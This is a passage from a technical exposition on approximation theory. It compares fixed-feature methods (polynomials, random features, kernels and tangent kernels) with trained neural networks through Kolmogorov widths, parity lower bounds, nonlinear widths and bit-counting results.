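where the remaining terms have degrees 4, 6, 8 and so on. The squared norm of the ReLU is 1/2. The terms of degree 0, 1 and 2 contribute 1/(2π), 1/4 and 1/(4π), which add up to 0.489. Polynomials of degree 2 therefore capture about 97.7% of the squared norm. In 1,000 dimensions, this takes about 500,000 features.

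| Degrees included | Features for d = 1,000 | Share of squared norm left | Relative root-mean-square error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 68.2% | 0.83 |
| 0 and 1 | 1,001 | 18.2% | 0.43 |
| 0, 1 and 2 | 501,500 | 2.3% | 0.15 |
| 0, 1, 2 and 4 | about 4.2 × 10¹⁰ | 0.9% | 0.10 |
| 0, 1, 2, 4 and 6 | about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 0.5% | 0.07 |

The harmonics in each row are the leading eigenfunctions and include every harmonic of each degree used, so no other list of equally many features has a smaller worst-case error on these neurons. Reducing the relative error from 0.15 to 0.10 takes about 84,000 times as many features. The general lower bound doesn't show how small the error is with 501,500 features, because $n^{-3/(d-1)}$ is still 0.96 and the constant $C_{d,\alpha}$ accounts for the rest of the reduction.

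For a fixed relative error ε, the number of features is polynomial in d, but the degree grows as ε shrinks. *Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients* (2020) shows that for ReLU and normal inputs, a degree of order $\varepsilon^{-4/3}$ is enough. The Hermite coefficients give a degree of about 90 for an error of 1%. The number of features becomes exponential in d when the degree must grow in proportion to d, which happens at a relative error of order $d^{-3/4}$.

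Step neurons reach this point at a coarser accuracy, of order $d^{-1/4}$. In 1,000 dimensions, 1,001 features leave 18% of a step neuron's squared norm unexplained, the same share as for ReLU. But 167 million features still leave 13%, and 8.4 trillion leave 10%. A polynomial needs degree 4 to approximate a ReLU neuron with a relative root-mean-square error of 0.1, and degree of about 650 to do the same for a step neuron.

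A bias can also make a ReLU neuron harder to approximate. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives Hermite coefficients for a normal variable with any mean, which is equivalent to adding a bias. If the bias is one standard deviation below zero, so the neuron is active on only 16% of inputs, the terms up to degree 2 capture 81% of the squared norm, compared with 97.7% without a bias.

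### Smooth activations and the size of the weights

For a smooth activation, we can rewrite $\eta_k$ as an average of the k-th derivative of σ, divided by a number that grows quickly with k. If this derivative is at most $B_k$ in absolute value, then

$$\mu_k\le\left(\frac{B_k}{d(d+2)\cdots(d+2k-2)}\right)^2 .$$

When d is much larger than k², there are about $d^k/k!$ harmonics of degree k. The total squared norm in degree k is therefore at most about

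$$\frac{B_k^2}{k!\,d^k}.$$

Each additional degree gains a factor of d in the denominator. Wu and Long show that if $B_k$ is at most of order k!, and the length of the weight vector plus the absolute bias is at most 1, then

$$W_n^2\ \lesssim\ \frac dn,$$

where $\lesssim$ means at most, up to a constant factor. The condition on the derivatives holds for the sine, the logistic curve and the other common smooth activations. Since networks with n neurons have a guaranteed squared error of order 1/n, fixed polynomials are at most a factor of about d behind this guarantee. There is no exponential cost.

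This is because such neurons are almost linear on the inputs they receive. On the unit sphere with d = 1,000, a weight vector v of length 1 gives v·x a typical size of about 0.03, and the arctangent is almost a straight line over that range. The neuron arctan(v·x) has a squared length of about 0.001. Using the 1,000 input variables as features leaves a squared error of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, less than a millionth of the neuron's squared length.

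Longer weight vectors change this. If the weight vector has length r, the k-th derivative of σ(rt) contains a factor of $r^k$, and the bound on the squared norm in degree k becomes

$$\frac{B_k^2}{k!}\Big(\frac{r^2}{d}\Big)^k .$$

For r well below $\sqrt d$, the low degrees contain nearly everything. At $r=\sqrt d$, the argument of the activation has a typical size of 1, and this bound no longer shrinks with d. Weights this large are not unusual in practice, because if every input variable has a typical size of 1, then |x| is about $\sqrt d$, and weights of length 1 have the same effect as weights of length $\sqrt d$ on the unit sphere.

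For the arctangent, Wu and Long calculated how the rate depends on r. Up to a factor polynomial in d and r, the squared width is at most

$$n^{-\min(1/2,\,1/r^2)} .$$

The introduction of their paper states the larger of the two exponents, but the proposition and its proof give the smaller one. For r = 2, halving this bound takes 16 times as many features, and for r = 5 it takes about 34 million times as many. These factors do not depend on d. At r = 1 the general result gives a better rate, d/n, so this bound is not always the best possible.

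Wu and Long also calculated the eigenvalues numerically for the arctangent, the logistic curve and two smooth relatives of ReLU (softplus and SiLU). In all four, the rate at a fixed r did not depend on d and became slower as r grew. They have proved this only for the arctangent. For the logistic curve, they credit an earlier result to Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014), who showed that polynomials can efficiently approximate networks with bounded weights.

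The exponential cost returns when r grows faster than $\sqrt d$. For the arctangent with $r=d^a$ and a between 1/2 and 1, Wu and Long prove that the squared width stays above order $1/d^3$ until n reaches about

$$2^{c\,d^{2a-1}},$$

up to a polynomial factor, where c > 0 depends on a. For a = 3/4, the exponent grows like $\sqrt d$, so the number of features grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential in d. For a = 1, it is exponential in d.

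For other common smooth activations, they prove that once the weight length r exceeds some power of d, the squared width stays above 1/poly(d) for all n up to $2^d$. The proof compares the neuron with a step or ReLU neuron. When r is large, a logistic neuron differs much from a step neuron only for inputs close to the step's boundary. For d = 1,000 and r = 1,000, only about 2.5% of inputs have |w·x| below 1. If this difference is smaller than the error that fixed features must leave on the step neuron, fixed features must also leave an error on the logistic neuron. Wu and Long therefore warn that a theory that keeps r bounded as d grows may show no difference between networks and linear methods.

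At $r=\sqrt d$, neither of the arctangent bounds is informative. For a logistic neuron at this scale, *Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients* shows that polynomials of degree $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$, up to smaller logarithmic factors, are enough for a root-mean-square error of ε. Even for an error of 1/d, about $d^{\log^2d}$ features are enough. That is more than any polynomial in d, but far fewer than the exponential number that ReLU neurons require at a relative error of order $d^{-3/4}$.

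## Random features, kernels and tangent kernels: which methods the bound covers

A lower bound on the Kolmogorov width holds for every list of n features. To apply it to a machine-learning method, we have to know which functions the method uses as features, how many there are, and whether they depend on the target.

### The features of each method

A random-feature model is a network with one hidden layer whose hidden weights and biases we draw at random and then keep fixed, so its features are the n random neurons.

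A linearised network looks more flexible, because all its parameters change during training. Let $f_\theta$ be a network with parameters θ, and let $\theta_0$ be their random initial values. If training moves the parameters only slightly, then

$$f_\theta(x)\approx f_{\theta_0}(x)+\sum_k(\theta_k-\theta_{0,k})\,\frac{\partial f_{\theta_0}(x)}{\partial\theta_k}.$$

The derivatives depend on the initial parameters and the input but not on the target, so they are fixed features, and the parameter changes are their coefficients. In a network with one hidden layer, the derivative with respect to $a_j$ is the neuron itself, and the derivative with respect to the i-th component of $w_j$ is $a_jx_i\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x+b_j)$. The initial network is one more feature, whose coefficient is always 1. So there are about as many features as parameters, or roughly 32,000 for 30 inputs and 1,000 neurons.

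A kernel method starts from a function K(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are, such as $e^{-|x-x'|^2}$. After training on n examples with inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, it returns a function of the form

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,K(x,x_i).$$

The labels affect only the coefficients $\alpha_i$. The features are the n functions $K(\cdot,x_i)$, so here n is the number of training examples.

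This holds even for the many kernels that correspond to infinitely many features. Such a kernel is an inner product K(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩, where φ(x) is an infinite list of feature values, and the method looks for a short weight vector w such that ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ fits the data. Any part of w that is orthogonal to φ(x₁), …, φ(xₙ) makes w longer without changing any prediction on the training examples. The best w is therefore a linear combination of these n vectors, which gives the formula above. This result is the representer theorem, and Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020) point out in *Approximate is Good Enough* that it covers all the usual ways of trading off the fit against the length of w.

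The same reasoning applies to a linearised network trained by gradient descent, since each step adds a combination of the network's gradients at the training inputs. The corresponding kernel, called the tangent kernel, is the inner product of the gradients at two inputs. A linearised network with a billion parameters and 10,000 training examples effectively has at most 10,001 features.

### A kernel method needs exponentially many examples

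The bound still holds when the features are drawn at random, because the counting argument applies to every draw and therefore to the average over draws. It therefore covers kernel methods, whose training inputs are usually random.

Hsu uses this to bound the amount of data. To guarantee an expected mean squared error of at most ε on every parity of d fair bits, a kernel method needs at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,2^d$$

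training examples. For 30 bits and ε = 0.1, that is about 966 million. The bound holds for every kernel, even if the method picks its own training inputs, as long as it picks them before seeing any labels.

Other algorithms can solve the problem easily if they can choose the inputs. Suppose we set $x_i$ to −1 and all other bits to +1. The parity is then −1 exactly if $x_i$ is one of its bits, so we can identify the parity from the labels of 30 such inputs, one for each bit. A kernel method given the same 30 examples has only 30 features, and very few of the billion possible parities are close to their span. Hsu notes that efficient algorithms for chosen inputs exist even when some labels are wrong.

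The bound applies to both the number of features in a linearised network and the number of training examples. To reach a squared error of 1/2 on every parity of 30 bits, the network needs about 537 million features, which requires about 16.8 million neurons, and about 537 million examples.

Kamath and colleagues prove another version of the dimension bound for nearly orthogonal functions. Take N functions of length 1 and arrange their inner products in an N × N matrix. Let λ be its smallest eigenvalue, which is 1 if the functions are orthonormal. Then a squared error of ε on every function requires

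$$n\ge\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\lambda}\Big)N .$$

(Their paper uses half the squared error, so its formula has an extra factor of 2.) The bound holds because the total squared error is at least the sum of the N − n smallest eigenvalues, each of which is at least λ. If no two functions have an inner product above 1/(2N) in absolute value, then λ is at least 1/2, and n must be at least (1 − 2ε)N.

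### Random features and a single ReLU neuron

In 2018 and 2019, several groups proved that gradient descent can train very large networks to a low error. Many of these proofs show that the hidden weights barely move, so the network behaves like a random-feature model. In *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, Yehudai and Shamir (2019) argued that such proofs cannot fully explain why training works, because random features cannot efficiently approximate even one ReLU neuron.

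In their theorem, the inputs are d independent standard normal variables, and the target is $\max(0,w^*\cdot x+b^*)$ with a weight vector of length $d^3$. The features can be any functions of Wx, where W is a matrix whose rows are random unit vectors, as long as their root-mean-square size is not too large an exponential in d. This includes random networks of any depth. The theorem states that there is a bias $b^*$, at most $6d^4+1$ in absolute value, such that for every $w^*$ of this length, a squared error of 1/50 or less almost always requires

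$$n\cdot\max_j|a_j|\ \ge\ \frac{e^{cd}}{200\,d^4},$$

where c is a positive constant. So either the number of features or the largest coefficient must be exponential in d.

The proof combines many ReLU neurons with the same direction but different biases into a zigzag wave. If the direction is random, the wave's inner product with any fixed function is exponentially small on average. A combination of features with moderate coefficients is therefore nearly orthogonal to the wave and cannot approximate it. If the features could approximate every neuron in the wave accurately enough, they could also approximate the wave, so they must fail on at least one neuron, and $b^*$ is that neuron's bias.

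The argument needs bounded coefficients because a huge coefficient could make up for a tiny inner product. Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that this condition was unnecessary. Kamath and colleagues removed it with their dimension bound, which involves only the span of the features. They proved that for any fixed ε < 1/2, exponentially many features are needed to bring the expected squared error on every such neuron below ε, however large the coefficients.

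An error of 1/50 or 1/2 is tiny relative to the size of these neurons. For d = 100, $w^*\cdot x$ has a typical size of one million. Dividing the neuron by $d^3$ gives it a weight vector of length 1 and divides the squared error by $d^6$. An error of 1/50 becomes $1/(50d^6)$, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ for d = 100. The theorem is therefore consistent with the earlier calculation, in which about d²/2 features left an error of only 2.3% of a ReLU neuron's squared norm.

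Wu and Long need neither the large weights nor the specially chosen bias. The inputs are uniform on the unit sphere, and the target is any ReLU or step neuron with a unit weight vector v and no bias. The features must be rotation-invariant, meaning that rotating the input has the same effect as rotating the random weights, and that rotating the weights does not change their distribution. Neurons with uniformly random directions satisfy this condition, and so do kernels that depend only on x·x′ if the training inputs are uniform on the sphere.

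Rotating the target and the features together changes neither the error nor the distribution of the features, so the expected error is the same for every v. It therefore equals the average over all v, and the eigenvalue bound gives a lower bound on that average. So Wu and Long's lower bound for fixed features also holds for the expected squared error on each individual neuron, with no limit on the coefficients. For up to $2^d$ features, however, it guarantees only that the expected error is at least 1/poly(d). It also guarantees an error of this size only with probability at least 1/poly(d) over the draw of the features, whereas Yehudai and Shamir's result holds for almost every draw.

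### Random features behave like low-degree polynomials

These theorems say little about the error for a realistic number of features. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, calculated it for inputs that are uniform on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$ and neurons σ(w·x) with random unit weights. Suppose the number of neurons satisfies

$$d^{\,\ell+\delta}\le n\le d^{\,\ell+1-\delta}$$

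for a fixed whole number ℓ and a small δ > 0. As d grows, the squared error then approaches that of the best polynomial of degree ℓ. With 100 inputs, for example, any number of neurons well between 10,000 and a million should give about the same error as a quadratic polynomial. The activation must have a nonzero component in every degree up to ℓ, which is why they used a shifted ReLU, max(0, z − 0.5), in their simulations.

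This result holds for each fixed target. If the target is a ReLU neuron without a bias, the error stays at about 2.3% of the neuron's squared norm from just above d² features almost up to d⁴, because such a neuron has no component of degree 3. For d = 100 inputs, this range is about 10,000 to 100 million features.

Random features are close to the best possible fixed features in this setting. Any linear method that fits all polynomials of degree ℓ needs about $d^\ell/\ell!$ features, and random neurons need only slightly more than $d^\ell$.

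Ghorbani and colleagues also studied the features given by the derivatives with respect to the hidden weights. With the same number of neurons, these fit polynomials of one degree higher, ℓ + 1. But each neuron contributes d features instead of one, and for the same number of features the two models have the same error. In simulations with up to 100 inputs, random features did no better than a constant on a quadratic target, the sum of the squares of half the variables minus the sum of the squares of the other half. The derivative features could learn this target but did no better than a constant on $\sum_i(x_i^3-3x_i)$.

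The result for random features carries over to kernels. If a kernel depends only on x·x′, then the kernel function centred at a random training input is a random neuron with that input as its weight vector. So with at most $d^{\ell+1-\delta}$ examples, no rotation-invariant kernel does better than the best polynomial of degree ℓ. Infinitely wide fully connected networks of any depth have tangent kernels of this type if their initial weights are independent normal variables with the same variance within each layer. To do better than a constant on the target $x_1^3-3x_1$, such a kernel needs roughly d³ examples, or a million when d = 100, although the target depends on only one variable.

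### A target that random ReLU neurons cannot approximate

The inputs in these results come from a sphere or a normal distribution. For inputs that are uniform on the cube $[-1,1]^d$, Hsu, Sanford and colleagues (2021), in *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs*, found nearly matching upper and lower bounds. Their targets are L-Lipschitz, meaning that moving the input by a distance h changes the function by at most Lh. Let Q(k) be the number of vectors of d whole numbers with length at most k. The number of random ReLU neurons needed for a root-mean-square error of ε is then between

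$$\tfrac14\,Q\!\Big(\frac{L}{18\,\varepsilon}\Big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \operatorname{poly}\!\Big(d,\frac L\varepsilon\Big)\,Q\!\Big(\frac{2L}{\varepsilon}\Big)^2 .$$

The lower bound comes from counting orthogonal waves. The upper bound comes from approximating the target by low-frequency waves and writing each wave as an average of random ReLU neurons. Both bounds are polynomial in d if L/ε is fixed, and exponential in d if L/ε grows like $\sqrt d$. Barron's class showed the same pattern.

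Hsu and colleagues also name a specific hard target. For 40 inputs and an error of 0.1, their theorem covers

$$f(x)=0.4\sqrt2\,\sin\big(\pi(x_1+x_2+\dots+x_{20})\big),$$

which has a root-mean-square size of 0.4. With fewer than about 34 billion random ReLU neurons, the chance of reaching an error of 0.1 is less than one half. But if we can choose the weights, 41 ReLU neurons are enough. The function varies only with the sum of the first 20 variables, which runs from −20 to 20, and a zigzag with 40 bends follows the sine with an error of about 0.05.

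The lower bound holds for random features drawn from any distribution in which reordering the input variables changes nothing and the bias is independent of the weights. There are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 of the 40 variables, and the corresponding sines are orthogonal. Reordering the variables turns any of these sines into any other, so random features have the same expected error on all of them. The expected error on the sine above therefore equals the average over all of them.

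A fixed list of features could include this sine, but a random draw that is symmetric in the variables cannot favour one set of 20 variables over another.

### Kernels with unlimited data

With unlimited data or infinitely many random neurons, the number of features no longer limits a kernel method, but we can limit the norm instead. A function's norm in a kernel's function space is the length of the shortest weight vector w that represents it.

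E and Wojtowytsch (2020), in *Kolmogorov Width Decay and Poor Approximators in Machine Learning*, asked how well kernel functions of norm at most t can approximate networks with one hidden layer. Their targets include infinitely wide networks, with a bound on the total size of the weights. For inputs that are uniform on the unit cube, d > 7 and certain random-feature and tangent kernels, they proved that the worst root-mean-square error is at least

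$$c_d\,t^{-4/(d-7)}$$

once t is large enough. They call this quantity a Kolmogorov width too, but it compares balls in two function spaces and does not involve n-dimensional spaces.

The proof uses Barron's lower bound. Suppose we keep only a function's components along the kernel's first n eigenfunctions. This changes a kernel function of moderate norm very little, because the eigenvalues of these kernels decrease quickly. But by Barron's bound, it changes at least one network function by an amount of order $n^{-1/d}/d$. The two functions therefore can't be very close together, since the two changes would then be nearly equal. Choosing the best n for each t gives the result.

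Halving the bound requires a norm 1,024 times as large for 47 inputs and about 34 million times as large for 107. Kamath and colleagues show that the number of examples required by the standard norm-based guarantees grows with the square of the norm, so a 1,024-fold increase means about a million times as many examples. But E and Wojtowytsch do not calculate $c_d$, so we cannot use their theorem to calculate the error for a given norm.

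### Features that depend on the target

All these bounds require the space of possible answers to be independent of the target. In practice, people often use the labels to tune a kernel, for example to choose how quickly the similarity of two inputs falls with distance. The method is then no longer linear. But if they choose among M kernels fixed in advance, all possible answers lie in a single space of dimension at most Mn, and the bound applies with Mn in place of n. A method that tries 20 kernels on the parities of 30 bits still needs at least 48 million examples for a squared error of 0.1.

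The bound is much less restrictive for methods that select a few features from a very long list, because it applies only to the length of the whole list. As Kamath and colleagues point out, a method that penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients can learn any finite class by using every member of the class as a feature. For parities, the list has $2^d$ features, but the final predictor may use only one. The representer theorem does not hold for this penalty, so the number of examples can also be far smaller than $2^d$, although the computer still has to search the whole list.

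Prior knowledge of the target can reduce the error even when the features are fixed. Ghorbani and colleagues repeated their experiment on $\sum_i(x_i^3-3x_i)$ with neurons whose weight vectors each had a single nonzero component. Refitting only the output coefficients then gave an error well below that of a constant. These fixed features suit sums of functions of one variable, a class with a much smaller Kolmogorov width.

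Pretraining can supply such knowledge automatically. If we train a network on other tasks, freeze its hidden layers and fit only a new output layer, we are using a linear method for the new target. The bound then applies to the class of targets that are still possible after pretraining. Suppose the inputs have 100 bits and the earlier tasks were all parities of the same ten bits. If the new target is also a parity of some of those ten bits, 1,024 features can represent every possibility. If it can be any parity of the 100 bits, we still need $2^{99}$ features for a squared error of 1/2, whatever the network learned before. If the earlier tasks included the new target, one feature may be enough.

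The bound also doesn't cover methods with a nonlinear readout. If the readout can be any function, d features are enough, because the d input variables determine the value of every target. Even taking the sign of a linear combination, as classifiers do, makes a large difference. When error is measured as the share of wrong signs, Kamath and colleagues could prove only that some simple classes require a number of features proportional to d. They showed that proving a lower bound that grows faster than any polynomial, for an explicit class, would also solve a long-standing problem about circuits with two layers of threshold gates, which was still open in 2020. Classification can also be easier than approximating the target's values, since Malykhin's construction for parities gets almost all the signs right with fewer than exponentially many features.

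Strong bounds do exist if the sign must be right on every input. The newest comparison of fixed and learned features, *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026), uses this criterion for the fixed features. The input consists of m blocks of m² bits, so d = m³. Each block has a rule that requires some of its bits to have particular values, and the target is +1 if the input satisfies at least one of the m rules. Getting every sign right takes at least $2^{cm}$ fixed features, for some constant c > 0.

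Barzilai trains a ReLU network with one hidden layer on this problem. Training updates the hidden weights once, using only the signs of the gradient, and then changes only the output coefficients. The second stage is therefore a linear method, but its features depend on the labels through the first step. After that step, some neurons count the bits in a block that differ from the corresponding bits in every example of a small group of positive examples, which helps detect whether the input breaks the block's rule.

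For a fixed expected error rate below 1/4, the whole procedure takes at most $\exp(O(m^{2/3}\log^2m))$ operations under any input distribution, whereas earlier proofs of such an advantage each assumed a particular distribution. The operation count also grows faster than any polynomial in d, but much more slowly than $2^{cm}$. The comparison slightly favors the network, which is allowed some errors, while the fixed features must make none. Kamath and colleagues had already found a class of $2^d$ functions for which getting every sign right requires at least $2^{c\,d^{1/4}}$ features, for some c > 0, while on the order of $d^4/\varepsilon$ random features are enough for an expected error rate of ε.

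## Nonlinear widths, stability and bits: is the comparison with networks fair?

A linear method with n features fits n numbers to the target, while a network with n neurons fits about (d + 2)n. The network's weights also enter its formula nonlinearly, so their later digits might store extra information about the target. Either difference could make comparing n features with n neurons unfairly favor the network.

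### Counting parameters

We can correct for the factor d + 2 by counting the network's parameters instead of its neurons. For Barron's class with C = 2πd and an error of 1/2, the bound C²/(4n) gave fewer neurons than fixed features from 14 variables on. Counting all of the network's roughly 39.5d²(d + 2) parameters raises that threshold to 20 variables. For 40 variables, the network has 2.65 million parameters, compared with 550 billion fixed features, a ratio of about 200,000 instead of the 8.7 million found by counting neurons.

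The correction does not affect rates. If the measured size of every network is multiplied by d + 2, reducing the error tenfold still increases that size by the same factor as before.

But a parameter count means little if a parameter can hold unlimited information. Mao and Xu give an extreme example, the formula

$$\theta_1\cos\big(\theta_2\cos\lfloor\theta_3x\rfloor\big),$$

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With only these three parameters, it comes as close as we like to any continuous function on the unit interval. $\theta_3$ divides the interval into cells and $\theta_1$ sets the overall scale. As $\theta_2$ grows, the values in the different cells change at unrelated speeds, so sooner or later they come close to any combination we want. For 100 cells and an accuracy of 0.01, we should expect to need a $\theta_2$ with roughly 220 digits. Writing down the 100 values directly, with two digits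 each, takes 200.

DeVore and colleagues point out that for any compact class of functions, we can draw a single curve that passes as close as we like to every member, so a nonlinear method needs only one parameter to reach any accuracy. A linear method cannot do this, because changing one coefficient only moves the approximation along a straight line. On the nonlinear method's curve, however, a tiny change in the parameter can produce a completely different function. A useful theory of nonlinear methods therefore has to restrict how the parameters depend on the target, or how the function depends on the parameters.

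### Continuous choice of parameters

The mildest restriction is continuity. Let N be the number of parameters. The manifold width is the smallest worst-case error of any method that chooses its N parameters continuously and turns them continuously into a function:

$$\inf_{a,M}\ \sup_{f\in F}\ \|f-M(a(f))\|,$$

where a maps each target to N numbers, M maps N numbers to a function, and both maps are continuous.

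We can bound this from below by the Bernstein width, the radius of the largest (N + 1)-dimensional ball around zero that fits inside the class:

$$b_N(F)=\sup_{\dim V=N+1}\ \sup\{r:\ \text{every }f\in V\text{ with }\|f\|\le r\text{ belongs to }F\}.$$

For N = 1, the ball is a disc of radius r. As the target moves once around the disc's edge, the parameter changes continuously and returns to its starting value, so at some point two opposite functions, f and −f, receive the same parameter. The method then gives the same approximation for both. They are 2r apart, so its error on one of them is at least r. The argument extends to any N because, by the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, a continuous map from a sphere in N + 1 dimensions to N numbers takes the same value at some pair of opposite points.

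This makes a ball inside the class more useful than it was for linear methods. The ball inside the hull of 1,024 orthonormal functions gave a lower bound of only 0.044 for 512 fixed features, whose true worst-case error is 0.707, but the same bound holds for every continuous method with 512 parameters. Keeping the 512 largest terms of the target achieves a worst-case error of 0.022. This is below the bound because the method is not a continuous one with 512 parameters. It also has to record which terms it kept, and that list changes abruptly when a dropped term becomes larger than a kept one.

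For neurons with activation max(0, z)^α, Siegel and Xu prove that the Bernstein width of the variation ball is at least of order

$$N^{-1/2-(2\alpha+1)/(2d)} .$$

Networks with one hidden layer achieve this rate, so no continuous method has a better exponent than they do on this class.

But the continuity requirement only matters if the class is connected. The parities of 20 bits form a finite set, so every map from parities to parameters is continuous, and we can number the parities and use the number as the only parameter. This set therefore has manifold width zero. Its convex hull does not, even though both have the same Kolmogorov width.

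### Stable methods and metric entropy

A continuous method can still be extremely sensitive to rounding errors. The Lipschitz width rules this out by limiting how fast the output can change. It is the smallest worst-case error when the N parameters come from a unit ball and moving them by a distance h changes the function by at most γh:

$$\inf_M\ \sup_{f\in F}\ \inf_{\|y\|\le1}\ \|f-M(y)\|,\qquad \|M(y)-M(y')\|\le\gamma\|y-y'\| .$$

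The infimum is also taken over the choice of norm for y. Petrova and Wojtaszczyk (2022), in *Limitations on approximation by deep and shallow neural networks*, use this width because a network with bounded weights is a map of this kind. They put no condition on how the method finds the parameters.

To see what stability costs, we need to measure the size of a class. Its metric entropy tells us how many balls of a given radius we need to cover it. The entropy number for B bits is the smallest radius at which $2^B$ balls are enough:

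$$\varepsilon_B(F)=\inf\{\varepsilon:\ 2^B\text{ balls of radius }\varepsilon\text{ cover }F\}.$$

Mao and Xu note that $\varepsilon_B$ equals the smallest worst-case error of any B-bit description of the target, since B bits are enough to specify any one of $2^B$ balls.

Stability limits how many bits each parameter can carry. Suppose a stable method has error at most ε/3. Two targets more than ε apart then have outputs more than ε/3 apart, so their parameters must differ by more than ε/(3γ). DeVore and colleagues calculate that the unit ball contains at most $(1+6\gamma/\varepsilon)^N$ such points, so the class can be covered by that many balls of radius ε. For γ = 2 and an error of 0.01, each parameter carries at most 8.6 bits.

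A stable method with N parameters therefore cannot beat the entropy number for N bits, up to a logarithmic factor. Siegel and Xu found that, for the variation ball, this number has the same order as the Bernstein width. So no stable method has a better exponent than a network with one hidden layer, and the same is true of continuous methods.

Stable methods can also reach the entropy rate. DeVore and colleagues describe a proof that in a Hilbert space, 26B parameters and a Lipschitz constant of 2 give an error of at most $3\varepsilon_B$. The proof starts with the centres of $2^B$ balls that cover the class. A random projection can map these centres into 26B dimensions while shrinking the distances between them by at most a factor of 2. Kirszbraun's theorem then extends this map to all functions, and its inverse to all parameter values, without increasing their Lipschitz constants. Each target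 is within $\varepsilon_B$ of some centre, so its parameters are within $\varepsilon_B$ of that centre's parameters. The inverse map at most doubles this distance, so the output is within $2\varepsilon_B$ of the centre and therefore within $3\varepsilon_B$ of the target.

On the variation ball, some stable method achieves the same rate as trained neurons, a rate that no linear method can match, so the advantage over fixed features does not depend on instability. The construction is impractical and does not use a network, and it leaves open whether the best network's weights change stably with the target.

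### On smooth functions, networks face the same limit

A stable nonlinear method can have a much better rate than fixed features only if the Kolmogorov width of the class is much larger than its entropy numbers. For functions whose derivatives up to order $s$ have a bounded mean square, both are of order $n^{-s/d}$. DeVore and colleagues report that the manifold width has this order too, so no continuous method, with or without a network, can avoid the curse of dimensionality on these classes.

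For networks with one hidden layer, dropping continuity hardly helps. If the derivatives are bounded everywhere and we measure the largest error at any point, n ReLU neurons leave a worst-case error of at least order

$$(n\log n)^{-s/d}.$$

The proof divides the cube into K cells and puts a small bump in each, pointing up or down. All $2^K$ combinations belong to the class. An approximation whose error is smaller than the height of a bump must have the same sign as the bump at every centre, so the networks must produce all $2^K$ sign patterns at K points. The largest K for which this is possible is the VC dimension of the networks. For n ReLU neurons in one layer, this dimension is at most of order n log n.

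Deep networks can do better. With a fixed number of neurons per layer and L layers, the VC dimension grows like L², so the lower bound becomes $L^{-2s/d}$, and deep networks achieve this rate. For functions of 20 variables with one bounded derivative, halving the error then takes 1,024 times as many parameters instead of about a million. This factor is $2^{d/2}$, which is still exponential in d. The rate is faster than any continuous method allows. Since a network's output always depends continuously on its weights, the choice of weights must be a discontinuous function of the target.

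Petrova and Wojtaszczyk prove similar limits for every compact class and every way of measuring the error. Suppose the entropy numbers of the class fall no faster than $n^{-\alpha}$ and the weights grow at most polynomially with the size of the network. Then, up to logarithmic factors, the error can fall no faster than $n^{-\alpha}$ for one layer of n neurons and no faster than $n^{-2\alpha}$ for n layers of fixed size. The exponent doubles because the Lipschitz constant of a deep network can grow exponentially with its depth, so each of its roughly n parameters can carry about n bits, or about n² in total. With one hidden layer, the Lipschitz constant grows only polynomially, so each parameter carries about log n bits.

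E and Wojtowytsch limit the size of the weights instead of the number of neurons. For a network with one hidden layer, let the norm be the sum over all neurons of $|a_j|$ times the total size of the neuron's input weights and bias. They prove that some functions with slope at most 1 are hard to approximate with networks of norm at most t, even infinitely large ones. The worst error falls no faster than

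$$t^{-2/(d-2)} .$$

We can choose n points in the cube so that, for every network of norm t, the network's average over these points differs from its average over the whole cube by at most a constant times $t/\sqrt n$. The distance from x to the nearest of these points is zero at all of them, but its average over the cube is at least of order $n^{-1/d}$, because most of the cube is at least that far, up to a constant, from any n points.

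If we choose about 8 trillion points in the 20-dimensional cube, the average distance to the nearest one is still at least 0.22. A network that is within 0.1 of this distance function everywhere has an average of at most 0.1 over the chosen points and at least 0.12 over the cube. With the constants that E and Wojtowytsch quote, its norm must then be more than 11,000. For an error of 0.05, the same calculation with more points gives a lower bound of almost 6 million.

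They prove the same exponent for the root-mean-square error and for networks with more hidden layers. They also show that networks approximate some single function this slowly at infinitely many values of t. A single function can't establish a lower bound for linear methods, because we could use it as a feature, but here the set of allowed networks is fixed in advance. When they published the result in 2020, they knew of no explicit example of such a function for the root-mean-square error.

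So networks avoid the curse of dimensionality only on suitable classes, such as variation balls of neurons or Barron's Fourier class, and it is far from enough for the functions to have one bounded derivative.

### Counting bits

Counting bits instead of parameters accounts for precision directly. Mao and Xu did this for several classical methods and several kinds of network. The table shows three of their results for fixed d, up to constant factors, where r is the order of the derivatives whose mean square is bounded.

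| Class and method | Error with N parameters | Guaranteed error with B bits | Limit for any method with B bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smooth functions, polynomials | $N^{-r/d}$ | $(B/\log B)^{-r/d}$ | $B^{-r/d}$ |
| ReLU variation ball, one hidden layer | $N^{-1/2-3/(2d)}$ | $(B/\log B)^{-1/2-3/(2d)}$ | $B^{-1/2-3/(2d)}$ |
| Smooth functions, deep ReLU networks | $N^{-2r/d}$ | $B^{-2r/(3d)}$ | $B^{-r/d}$ |

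A network with one hidden layer loses almost nothing when its parameters are stored with finite precision. In ten dimensions, a network with a million parameters needs about 33 bits for each of them, plus a constant. The approximation rates therefore do not depend on storing information in digits far past the decimal point.

The advantage of deep networks on smooth functions disappears when we count bits instead of parameters. Their faster rate in parameters comes from a construction whose weights can be as large as $2^{cN}$ for some constant c, and a small error in one layer can grow exponentially through later layers. Mao and Xu's proof therefore allows for about N² bits per parameter, or N³ in total, which gives a worse rate than polynomials achieve. They note that a better construction might need fewer bits. If N bits per parameter were enough, the total B would be N² and the rate would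 be exactly $B^{-r/d}$, which is the best any method can achieve.

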